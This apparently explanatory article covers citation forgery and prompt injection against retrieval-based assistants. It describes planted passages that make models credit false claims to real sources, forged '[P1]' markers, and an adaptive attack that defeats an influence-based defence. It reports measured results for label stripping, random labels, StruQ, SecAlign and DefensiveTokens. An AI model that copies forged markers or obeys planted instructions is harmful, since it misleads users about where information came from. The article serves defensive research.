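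Guo's study tested six small models with public weights, all of which wrote bracketed markers in prose, so it can't show whether another citation format would be safer. A list of claims with a separate citation field might reduce false credits or increase them. Each result also covers only 100 questions, so differences of a few points may be chance.

### Would the usual checks catch it?

Guo had another language model check whether each cited passage supported its claim. The checker rejected most of the false attributions, but it also rejected 59% of legitimate citations. Many of these errors involved sentences such as "this information is from [S2]", which contain no fact to compare with the passage. Software that deleted every rejected claim would remove most of the good answers.

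Guo also argues that support checks fail in principle, because they examine only the cited passage and can't find the one that caused the error. This is too pessimistic, because protecting the employee only requires establishing that the cited passage doesn't support the claim, which is true in these attacks. A better checker, or a claim list that separates facts from remarks about sources, could greatly reduce false rejections. Guo is right that the company couldn't use the check to identify which passage to remove.

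Guo proposes a defence that uses deletion to find the passage that influenced the answer most. If the answer cites a different passage, the software removes the most influential one and asks again. On the reference model, this reduced false credits from 13% to 7% for the strongest attack without instructions, but raised a false alarm for 15% of the answers with citations. For attacks that used explicit instructions, false credits fell from 13% to 3%, with a false-alarm rate of 6%. Accuracy on clean questions stayed the same.

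With three passages, the full test takes four runs of the model for each answer, which may be acceptable for a legal report but too much computation for a busy chatbot. The test also works poorly on models whose ordinary citations often point to a less influential passage. On some of these models, the same threshold would raise false alarms for 28% to 45% of answers. An attacker who knew about the defence could also adapt. In a test of such an attack, false credits rose to 21%, and the defence reduced them only to 12%.

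### Forged markers in passages

An attacker can also write text that imitates the system's labels. If the office information page contains "[P1]" after a false rule, the model may copy the marker along with the rule. An attacker could even put a fake P1 heading inside P4, followed by a different version of the handbook.

One defence is to remove anything that looks like a label from the passages before the model receives them. The closest test of this comes from Chen and colleagues, whose filter removes fake markers of the boundary between instructions and data. The filter repeats until nothing changes, because deleting one marker can create another. For example, deleting the inner "[P1]" from "[P[P1]1]" leaves "[P1]".

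Filtering out exact copies of the real boundaries wasn't enough for models without StruQ's training. On the ordinary Llama model, fake boundaries succeeded 96% of the time when they matched the real ones and 85% of the time when they contained a typo. After StruQ's training, none of the near-copies worked more than 1% of the time. Putting quotation marks around the data did little, since the strongest handwritten attack still succeeded 85% of the time. Citation labels do a different job from these boundaries, so the figures may not carry over, but they are a good reason not to rely on a filter alone.

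Stripping can also damage legitimate text, such as a research paper's own "[3]", and a quotation from the cleaned copy may no longer match the original. OpenAI's recommended markers reduce this problem because they use rare characters, which the software can delete from a passage with little risk of removing legitimate text.

If citations have their own field, a forged marker that the model copies into the "text" field is only text, as long as the display doesn't turn it into a link. The forgery could still mislead the model when it fills in the citation field. But if the model credits P1 with a rule from the fake heading, the software can compare the quotation with the real P1 and find that the words aren't there. Attribution is harder to check in free prose with no quotation.

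Unpredictable labels should make forgery harder, though this is an argument from probability and not a test result. If every answer uses P1 to P4, an attacker who writes "[P1]" always names a real passage. Three random characters drawn from lower-case letters and digits give 36³ = 46,656 possible labels. If four are in use, a guess matches one about once in 11,700 attempts. The software should issue new labels for each request, since an attacker who can question the assistant might otherwise learn them.

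Random labels wouldn't stop the line in P4, because it refers to the remote-work procedure by name and the model can find the matching label. Shuffling the passages would also make their positions harder to predict, but some passage would still occupy the position the model is biased toward.

Removing commands from passages is riskier than removing labels. The staff handbook might contain the sentence "Ignore the earlier memo, which allowed only two days." This looks like an attack, but it contains what the model needs to know about P3. *The Hidden Cost of Prompt Injection Defense* (2026), a research note from the University of Illinois, measures how often defences lose such content. The researchers planted instructions that also contained information needed for the task, such as a university's name when the model had to list the universities in a document. This let them tell whether the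 model obeyed the sentence, used it as data or ignored it.

None of the 48 combinations of model and defence did well at both keeping needed content and resisting planted instructions. Without a defence, Llama 3.3 70B kept 96.5% of the needed content but resisted only 47.8% of the planted instructions. With the SecAlign defence, it resisted 99.3% and kept 71.0%. The DefensiveTokens defence resisted 97% to 98% on two smaller models but kept less than half of the content. Further training can reduce this loss. In editing tasks, it raised the share of content that a SecAlign model kept from 46.5% to 83.2%, while the model still resisted more than 99% of the instructions. A company that adds such a defence to its assistant should test it on honest passages that contain commands, including those that tell staff which documents to ignore.
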